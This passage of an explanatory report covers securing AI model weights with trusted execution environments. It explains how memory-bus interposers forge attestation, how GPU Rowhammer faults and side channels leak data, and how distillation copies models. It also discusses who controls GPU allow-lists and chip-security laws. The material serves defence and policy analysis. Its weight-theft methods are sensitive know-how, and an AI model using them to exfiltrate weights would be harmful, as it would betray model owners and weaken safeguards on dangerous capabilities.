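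Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer for less than €50, according to KU Leuven. SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw. Intel says an integrity mode in some newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against this kind of attack. That mode detects altered memory, so it shouldn't stop TEE.fail, which only needs to observe memory traffic.

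### Why a forged report looks genuine

A signature proves that whoever made it had the private key, but it doesn't show which machine they used. In the earlier toy example, the private key was 7 and the public key was (33, 3). If a report's fingerprint is 5, the chip raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 14. A thief who knows the private key can calculate the same 14 on a laptop. The key-release service checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so both signatures pass.

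Many signature methods use a random number, so two signatures on the same report can differ and both be valid. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen signing key once somebody discovers the theft, but nobody has a reason to investigate if the thief uses the key only once and keeps quiet.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues took their keys from the main processor and did not need to break the GPU. They presented a forged report for the CVM together with a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer. This worked against two applications built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in Intel's TEE. One was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

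The GPU's report doesn't identify the CVM that uses the GPU. The service relies on approved software in the CVM to make sure the report comes from the right GPU, but the forged report described a CVM that didn't exist.

In the key-release exchange described earlier, such a thief would put their own public key, (85, 3), into the forged report. The service would use it to encrypt the data key, 8, and return 2. The thief could then decrypt 2 to get 8, and the approved GPU would never receive the data key.

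A decryption key held only in the GPU would have stopped this use of a borrowed report. If the service encrypted the 8 with the GPU's public key, (33, 3), it would return 17, which is useless without the private key inside that GPU.

The thief could then rent or buy a genuine GPU and connect it to a fake CVM. The GPU would decrypt the weights itself, but the thief's software could make it copy them out, unless the GPU also checked its own tasks and shut out the host, as Huawei's prototype does. Adding the CVM's identity to the GPU's report would not stop this attack, because a thief with the processor's attestation key can forge that identity too.

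### Physical attacks are "out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel said it didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the two earlier attacks, because this type of memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against someone with physical access. Intel's later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), names three recent generations of Xeon processors and says the newer research doesn't change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

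Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who taps the PCIe link or removes the GPU from the server, but excludes one who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside. That memory is unencrypted, but probing it is difficult and could easily destroy the chip. The CPU's memory is easier to reach, but it is encrypted. In a design that uses a confidential virtual machine, the weights pass through both memories, so a thief can attack whichever is easier.

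These positions are reasonable if the model owner trusts the operator to guard the building, but they leave a large gap if the operator is the suspected thief. Confidential computing then protects the weights from the operator's ordinary software and from staff who can't enter the machine room, but not from somebody who can fit an interposer. The protection is weakest when an owner sends a model to a customer's own data centre, where the customer controls the doors, the cameras and the repair staff.

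RAND's SL4 requires a TEE that resists physical attack. Servers that are vulnerable to TEE.fail don't meet that condition, however recent their updates.

### Checking who has the machine

Since current processors can't be repaired with an update, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure place, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does this with certificates. An organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence.

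This helps even if a key is stolen. Suppose the trusted organisation manages processors 201 and 202, and a thief extracts the key from their own processor, 999. Intel's certificate links the stolen key to 999, so the thief can forge reports about the software running on 999 but can't make them appear to come from 201 or 202.

Such a check would also have stopped the attack that used a borrowed GPU report. If the CVM really runs on a guarded processor, its approved software can make sure that the GPU is its own.

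Several systems can vouch for a machine in this way:

| System | Who vouches for the processor | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company, through a key from AMD | Intended for cloud companies, and covers only AMD processors |
| Intel's POE | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel processors |
| DCEA | A cloud company | Relies on a TPM, another security component with its own flaws, and takes about 300–550 milliseconds to get its report |
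| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Relies on the organisation to guard its machines and keep its certificates current |

In tests on Intel machines in Google's and Microsoft's clouds, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

These certificates record who manages a processor, which is only indirect evidence of where it is. If someone removes a processor from the building, its certificate stays valid until the organisation revokes it. Sakurai also excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. An owner who distrusts the operator therefore gains little from the operator's certificate and would need an independent company to control access to the servers.

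Tamper detection addresses part of that problem. A hardware security module can erase its keys when sensors detect that someone has opened its case. A server could do the same, but it would also have to clear the weights from GPU memory. AI servers are harder to seal than a small module because they need a lot of cooling and technicians open them to replace parts. Sensors also protect less well against an operator who has months to study an identical server and work out how to bypass them.

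An unexplained restart is a simpler warning sign, because fitting an interposer normally requires someone to switch the server off and remove a memory module. When the server starts again, its CVM has to request the data key, and the owner could refuse until a trusted inspector, who must be independent of the operator, has looked inside.

### Getting the data key from a genuine machine

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a system without stealing its processor's attestation key. In Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential programs in SGX, every participating server holds the same master key in its TEE. The researchers watched the memory of one server and extracted a private key that the TEE used to receive secrets. This gave them the master key and access to all the confidential data on the network.

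A fleet of GPU servers that share a data key has the same weakness, because a leak from one server exposes the whole model. Each CVM temporarily holds a private key for receiving the data key, and then the data key itself. The published targets didn't include a model's data key, so it is unclear how easily the method would work on a CVM that uses its temporary key once and erases it. But every restart creates another opportunity for attack, and an operator can restart a server as often as the key-release service allows.

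The researchers also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside an AMD CVM. The CVM used a feature of AMD's Zen 5 server processors that hides its encrypted memory from software on the host, but an interposer can still read the encrypted data. OpenSSL's code is written to avoid revealing a key through its timing, but this doesn't protect the key when the memory encryption reveals repeated values.

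A dishonest administrator of the key-release service could steal the weights without special equipment. They could approve an extraction program, run it on a genuine machine and receive the data key in the normal way. Every signature would be valid, because the chips would be signing accurate reports of a program that the policy allowed. Location checks and tamper sensors wouldn't detect the theft. The main defences, described earlier, are shared approval of policy changes and logs that the administrator can't alter.

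### Weak points in NVIDIA's own protection

A thief who has neither a false identity nor the data key can still try to read the weights from a working GPU. Gu and colleagues found several leaks in the traffic between a CVM and an H100, but none exposed the weights.

The most serious weakness involves the commands that the driver sends to the processor managing the GPU. Their contents are encrypted, but most of the information that organises them in a queue is not. Someone who controls the host can track which commands are in progress. They can also change the markers for the start and end of the queue, which could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

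The team also timed small transfers. Those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so the delay could reveal the size of a transfer. Finally, they scanned the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which a host can reach the H100's control settings. Confidential mode blanked nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned data, and NVIDIA hasn't published what they all do.

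Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the queue information and making transfer times less revealing. Their tests used driver versions 550 and 570, so newer drivers may behave differently. They could not determine whether the part of the traffic handled by NVIDIA's closed CUDA software was secure.

Researchers know less about what timing reveals when a language model runs in a TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that nobody has studied this systematically for the main operations of these models. It also mentions a February 2026 attack on designs that keep only part of a model inside a TEE. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns another possible leak, between GPUs that share one host's memory.

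### Faults in GPU memory

Memory cells store bits as tiny electrical charges. If a program accesses one row of cells rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. The researchers found eight flipped bits across the four memory banks they tested. *GPUBreach* (2026) then used such faults to change the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is stored. One flipped bit can change a recorded location from 12 (1100 in binary) to 13 (1101), which may belong to someone else. According to the University of Toronto, where the researchers work, an attacker who has falsified these tables can read and change anything in the GPU's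 memory.

NVIDIA mainly recommended switching on error correction, which stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. That was enough while the faults were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce many more, between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off. Some blocks had two or three wrong bits.

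With error correction on, the A6000 detected an error it couldn't correct about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. But the researchers could still gain full privileges. Three wrong bits can make the correction circuit accept false data. Even when the GPU detects two wrong bits, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program can use the false data in that time. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

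It is uncertain how far this threatens encrypted weights. The attacker has to run their own program on the GPU, which somebody who only sends prompts can't do. The threat is greater if customers share a GPU, or if an intruder has taken over a minor program in the CVM. The largest models run mostly on GPUs with HBM, a different type of memory, and *GPUHammer* found no flipped bits on an A100 with HBM. But those tests are weak evidence that HBM is safe, because they used the older method, which produced thousands of times fewer faults on the A6000 than GPUThor did. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in one of NVIDIA's validated setups use GDDR7, a newer relative of the vulnerable memory, so an owner should ask for tests of GDDR7 too.

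### Making a stolen memory copy harder to use

CloakLM, software from June 2026 that scatters a model's weights around GPU memory, is designed on the assumption that some attackers will get a raw copy of that memory. Without CloakLM, Jain and colleagues could rebuild up to 11 GB of weights from memory dumps in about eight hours, but with it running, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time.

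CloakLM moves the weights in 2 MB pages, so 64 MB fills 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. That is too many to try, but a thief might not have to try them all if the numbers on neighbouring pages have patterns that help to match them. A thief who has a copy can also work on it for years.

Shuffling took between 1.5 and 3 seconds in CloakLM's tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, with no measurable slowdown between shuffles. The CloakLM paper describes the overall slowdown as negligible if the shuffle is repeated every 1,000 passes through the model, but this depends on how long a pass takes. If each pass took 30 milliseconds, 1,000 would take 30 seconds, and a pause of 1.58 seconds would add about 5%.

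Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against an attack that reads PCIe traffic, although they simulated the recording equipment in software. Confidential computing already encrypts that traffic, so CloakLM is most useful on accelerators without confidential computing, or as a second barrier if the GPU's access controls fail. CloakLM still needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM) or a similar boundary around it to protect against a dishonest operator.

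### Approved software that gives the weights away

An attacker can avoid all of these hardware problems by taking over the program that serves the model. This program reads requests from strangers, and a flaw in how it handles them could let an attacker run commands inside the CVM. The hardware would protect those commands just as it protects the owner's program. Attestation wouldn't reveal the break-in, because it describes the program as it was at startup.

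Malicious code can also be in the CVM image before the owner measures it. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package that many Linux systems include. If the image contains a package like that, the measurement will be accurate, but the owner will unknowingly approve a compromised image. A reproducible build would catch an operator who adds hidden code while compiling, but not harmful code in the source, because everyone who compiles that source gets the same program. The owner can reduce the risk by including fewer packages and having people review each change.

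Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model after an intruder has broken in. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 40 KB of text a second. If hardware outside the CVM limits the server to 100 KB a second, an intruder needs about 116 days to send out a one-terabyte model, instead of 13 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection.

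A thief can cut the time to 29 days by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the copy somewhat less accurate. An intruder who controls 100 servers could send a different part of the full 16-bit model from each and finish in little more than a day, so the owner has to track the total data sent by all servers. The limit also doesn't stop an operator who can disconnect the limiting device or carry the weights out of the building on a drive.

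### Copying the model through its answers

Even if the encryption is perfect, users may be able to work out a model's weights from its outputs. For example, a toy model might multiply three inputs by its weights, 12, 7 and 30, and add the results. A user who enters 1, 0 and 0 gets 12. Entering 0, 1 and 0 gives 7, and entering 0, 0 and 1 gives 30, so the user learns all the weights without breaking into the server.

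A large language model has too many weights, combined in too complicated a way, for anyone to work them all out like this from ordinary text. But a thief can use distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. The imitation has different weights and is usually weaker, especially on subjects the thief didn't ask about, but it can cost much less to train than a new model of similar ability.

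A limit that slows the theft of weights barely affects this kind of copying. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 GB, or 0.4% of the size of a one-terabyte model. The server in the example above would produce them in about 28 hours without reaching its limit, and they would look like ordinary traffic.

The owner can limit how much each customer can ask, look for customers who seem to be collecting training data, and avoid returning the model's detailed probabilities for each word, since an imitator can learn more from them than from the text alone. A determined thief can still spread the questions over many accounts. Slowing competitors down may be enough if they are the owner's main concern, but a weaker copy could still do serious harm if it keeps a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a weapon.

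## Who decides which GPUs may decrypt

Restricting a model to particular GPUs requires a list of the approved ones, and whoever can edit that list controls who can run the model. The model's owner could remove a GPU from the list to shut out a thief or a customer who is behind on payments.

### Who could control the list

| Party | What it could do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Cut off a customer, or insist on new terms or software | Contracts, and customers' freedom to choose another model |
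| Chip maker | Revoke a real GPU's certificate, or certify a fake GPU | The owner's own list, and the damage to its business |
| Operator | Approve its own machines, including one that runs an extraction program | A rule that the owner must agree to every change |
| Government | Order a company under its laws to add or remove GPUs | Courts, and suppliers in other countries |

A model owner can withdraw only its own models, but a chip maker can block a GPU from receiving keys to many owners' models. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate, every key-release service that checks for revocation would refuse that GPU. Revocation wouldn't let NVIDIA decrypt anything, because the owners keep the data keys.

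If the model's owner wants protection from the operator of the GPUs, the operator is the worst choice to decide which GPUs may decrypt the weights. But an operator with no say in the decision has to trust the owner not to cut off its access, which matters more now that owners send models to customers' own buildings.

### Models on other people's machines

In May 2026 Dell announced that Google's Gemini models would run on Dell servers in customers' data centres, through Google Distributed Cloud. Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres* reports that Dell is also working with SpaceXAI to bring SpaceXAI's Grok models to customers' sites, or to "hybrid" systems that combine local machines with a cloud.

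Cost is one reason to run models locally. Dell said that one of its developers had used a billion tokens in 24 hours and run up a cloud bill of $3,400, or $3.40 per million tokens. Dell, which sells local machines, claims they can cut such spending by up to 87% over two years. That figure is for open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't show what a customer would save by running Gemini locally.

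The other reason is data sovereignty, meaning control over where data goes and whose laws apply to it, which IT-Online's *Dell closes the gap between AI ambition and outcomes* (2026) lists among customers' priorities. A bank that won't send its records to Google's cloud might run Google's model in its own building. Google would gain a customer, but the bank's staff could open the server holding the model.

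It is unclear who holds the decryption keys for Gemini or Grok on these systems. In NVIDIA's design, the model owner sets the rules for when a key management system on the customer's premises releases the keys, but it is also unclear whether Google or SpaceXAI uses that design. In a hybrid system, the Grok weights might not leave SpaceXAI's cloud.

Companies also deploy models abroad. Through OpenAI for Countries, for example, OpenAI works with governments on AI infrastructure. In its security statement, OpenAI says that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval, that it will assess the risks before deploying each new model, and that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. The statement promises "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptography, but doesn't say who holds the keys or whether OpenAI restricts the weights to named GPUs. OpenAI clearly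 intends to decide who gets access, but a contract could give it that power without special encryption.

### Choosing to encrypt and having to

In all these cases, a model's owner decides whether to encrypt it. A GPU needs the data key to run an encrypted model, but it can still run other owners' unencrypted models without that key.

The same hardware could support a compulsory scheme. The GPU would run a model, even an unencrypted one, only after checking that somebody had approved it, or would release newly trained weights only after encrypting them.

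### Chips that enforce agreed rules

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexHEG, a mechanism by which chips could enforce an international agreement on AI. A sealed case would hold the accelerator, its memory and a separate secure processor, and everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through that processor. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

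One possible rule would require weights to be encrypted before they leave the chip. After a company trained a model on flexHEG chips, the secure processor would encrypt the finished weights so that only a chosen set of flexHEG chips could decrypt them. Those chips might also have to apply certain safeguards whenever they ran the model. The rule would prevent the readable copies that training normally leaves behind, and the chips' physical case would make it harder to attach a TEE.fail-style interposer to the memory.

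Whoever writes the rules then decides which GPUs may decrypt. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each update should need signatures from a minimum number of authorised parties, and that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. If an update needed signatures from four of six parties, any four could impose a restriction on the other two, and any three could block updates until the chips stopped working.

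To limit this power, chips could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum number of chips working together. A customer's chips would then keep running, but an encrypted model might not, because its owner could still require the stricter rules before decryption. The proposal also calls for open-source designs and rules out "phoning home" (sending out information) without the device owner's permission.

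In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version could work but unsure how secure it would be. The need for cooling makes AI hardware hard to seal, but they estimated that a 2 cm copper wall would leave a 700-watt chip only about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure, which a GPU could tolerate. They didn't know whether a state could break into the best enclosures. An attacker who could trigger the self-disabling mechanism remotely might also destroy a whole fleet of GPUs.

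### GPUs that load only certified models

An online post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes a simpler and stricter rule, under which a GPU would refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. The author worries about open-weight models because people can run them without the monitoring that AI companies apply on their own servers.

A certifying body would examine a model and sign a fingerprint of its weights. The GPU would recompute the fingerprint and check the signature before loading the model. The post compares this with the HTTPS certificates that browsers check, but those mainly confirm who controls a web address, which is easy to test. The author acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably determine whether a model is safe.

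The author therefore considers certifying only the original version of each published model, assuming that its developer built in reasonable safeguards. The GPU would then also reject harmless versions that researchers and hobbyists had fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes a model's fingerprint. To reduce this problem, the author suggests applying the rule only to models at or above ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic requires stronger protection against misuse. But a GPU couldn't determine a model's abilities from its weights, so somebody would have to classify every model first.

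The author would ideally put the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. An operator may be able to alter software on its own server, so a check in the chip's firmware would be harder to bypass. Even then, a user could disguise a model as a weather forecasting or engineering program, because those also use GPUs to multiply tables of numbers. To prevent this, the GPU would have to reject every unapproved program, including ones unrelated to AI.

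A proof of concept exists on AMD's SEV-SNP, but its author considers the economics a bigger obstacle than the technology. NVIDIA has little reason to restrict what its customers can run unless a government requires it.

### What chip-security laws require

So far, US legislation has focused on where chips go, not on which models they run. The main example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to detect AI chip smuggling. According to the Act, better checks could also allow larger shipments to partner countries.

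The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes it as light regulation that doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one wasn't yet law.

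*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's sponsor published in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism could be a regular inventory at the customer's site, a trusted company's statement that it can account for every chip, or a location check in which a chip answers a "ping" from a server at a known place.

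A ping works because signals take time to travel. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. If the chip signs its answer with its private key, the operator can't easily use a different chip to reply. The check uses the same kind of identity as a key-release service, so somebody who stole the private key could defeat both.

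The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

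Some supporters of chip checks find the bill too weak. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to hide the evidence. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill passes.

Huizenga's text lets the department record the location and current user of each exported chip. It exempts chips inside the US and doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places). The text doesn't mention model weights or encryption, and the record wouldn't control any decryption keys, but a model's owner or a later law could use it to decide which GPUs should receive them.

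The AI Overwatch Act, which is also due to be added to the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Neither bill, as reported, requires anyone to encrypt weights.

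In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which used licences to restrict exports of some models' weights. The department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to protect the most capable general-purpose models against cyberattacks, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 includes encrypting unreleased weights. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to restrict those weights to named GPUs.

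### The older case against trusted computing

Attestation met strong resistance in the early 2000s, when technology companies planned to put it in ordinary PCs. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing" in a 2002 essay. He argued that these PCs would obey software and media companies instead of their owners.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a narrower case in 2003. He accepted that isolated memory could protect users, but objected to attestation that a computer's owner couldn't override. With such attestation, a website or film company could refuse to deal with anyone who ran software it disliked, so users would lose their choice of software even if no law took it away. Copy protection gave people practical reasons to worry, as when Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's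 *1984* from customers' Kindles in 2009 after finding that the seller had no right to supply them.

Schoen's remedy was an override that would let a computer's owner choose the contents of its attestation. A model owner couldn't rely on encryption if a customer's server had this override, because the customer could make the server report an approved program while running one that copied out the weights.

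Supporters can reply that an owner who encrypts its own model restricts only that model. The customer can run any other model on the same GPU. Without encryption, the customer could probably use a secret model only through the supplier's cloud. Attestation can also protect users from powerful companies, as Apple tries to do with Private Cloud Compute.

This reply is weaker if every leading model requires software from the same short list, because customers who want those models would have no real alternative. It also doesn't apply to compulsory checks, which a government could impose with much less effort once most GPUs have the necessary hardware.

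### Open models and small developers

Letting a model's owner choose which GPUs can decrypt its weights doesn't affect models that are already open, but it could change which models companies publish in future. A company that releases open weights because customers want to run the model locally could give those customers encrypted weights instead. Customers could still keep their data on their own machines, but researchers would be unable to inspect or modify the model.

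If certification were compulsory, a small developer who made 20 fine-tuned versions of an open model would need 20 certificates. A large AI company could spread the cost over millions of users and might welcome a rule that kept smaller competitors out.

### Dependence on one chip maker

Chip identity can easily serve more than one purpose, as NVIDIA has shown. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing must install its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software lets NVIDIA verify GPUs' identities and locations during US government inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that NVIDIA hasn't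 said how it will punish companies that don't comply.

Fleet Intelligence uses the same root-of-trust certificates and online attestation service as NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. NVIDIA has published the source code of the program that runs on customers' machines, so customers can see what data it collects. They still have to rely on NVIDIA's decisions about certificates.

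In August 2025 NVIDIA said that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). For a customer whose only useful model is encrypted, revoking a GPU's certificate would have much the same effect as a kill switch after the next restart, although the GPU could still do other calculations.

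Model owners can reduce their dependence on a chipmaker by supporting several makers' chips, but this gives thieves more kinds of hardware to attack. They can also decide on each revocation themselves, though this could leave a GPU with a stolen key on the approved list.

### When a foreign supplier withdraws

A customer in another country can lose access to a model because of a dispute with its owner or an action by the owner's government. According to the post about certified GPUs, public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models stopped for a time and resumed after a White House evaluation. Access to chips carries a similar risk. The industry news site Capacity reported that a draft US rule would extend export licensing from about 40 countries to nearly every country, with a simpler review for buyers of up to 1,000 GB300 GPUs. The draft could still change or lapse, but it shows why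 some governments see foreign AI hardware as a threat to their independence.

A customer could keep using a local copy of an encrypted model during an internet outage if the key-release service were also local, but not if the owner withdrew the key. The customer could keep an open model as a backup, though it might be weaker.

The parties could also split the wrapping key so that the owner can't withdraw it alone. With the two-of-three split described earlier, the owner, the customer and an independent trustee could each hold one share. Normally, the owner and the customer would supply their shares to an approved program in a TEE. If the owner withdrew without good reason, the trustee could supply its share instead. The TEE would have to combine the shares without revealing the key to the customer, who could otherwise decrypt the weights anywhere.

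Under this arrangement, the owner cannot cut off a customer without the trustee's agreement, even if it suspects the customer of theft. The trustee would also need to be outside the reach of the owner's government, which could otherwise order both of them to cut off a customer.
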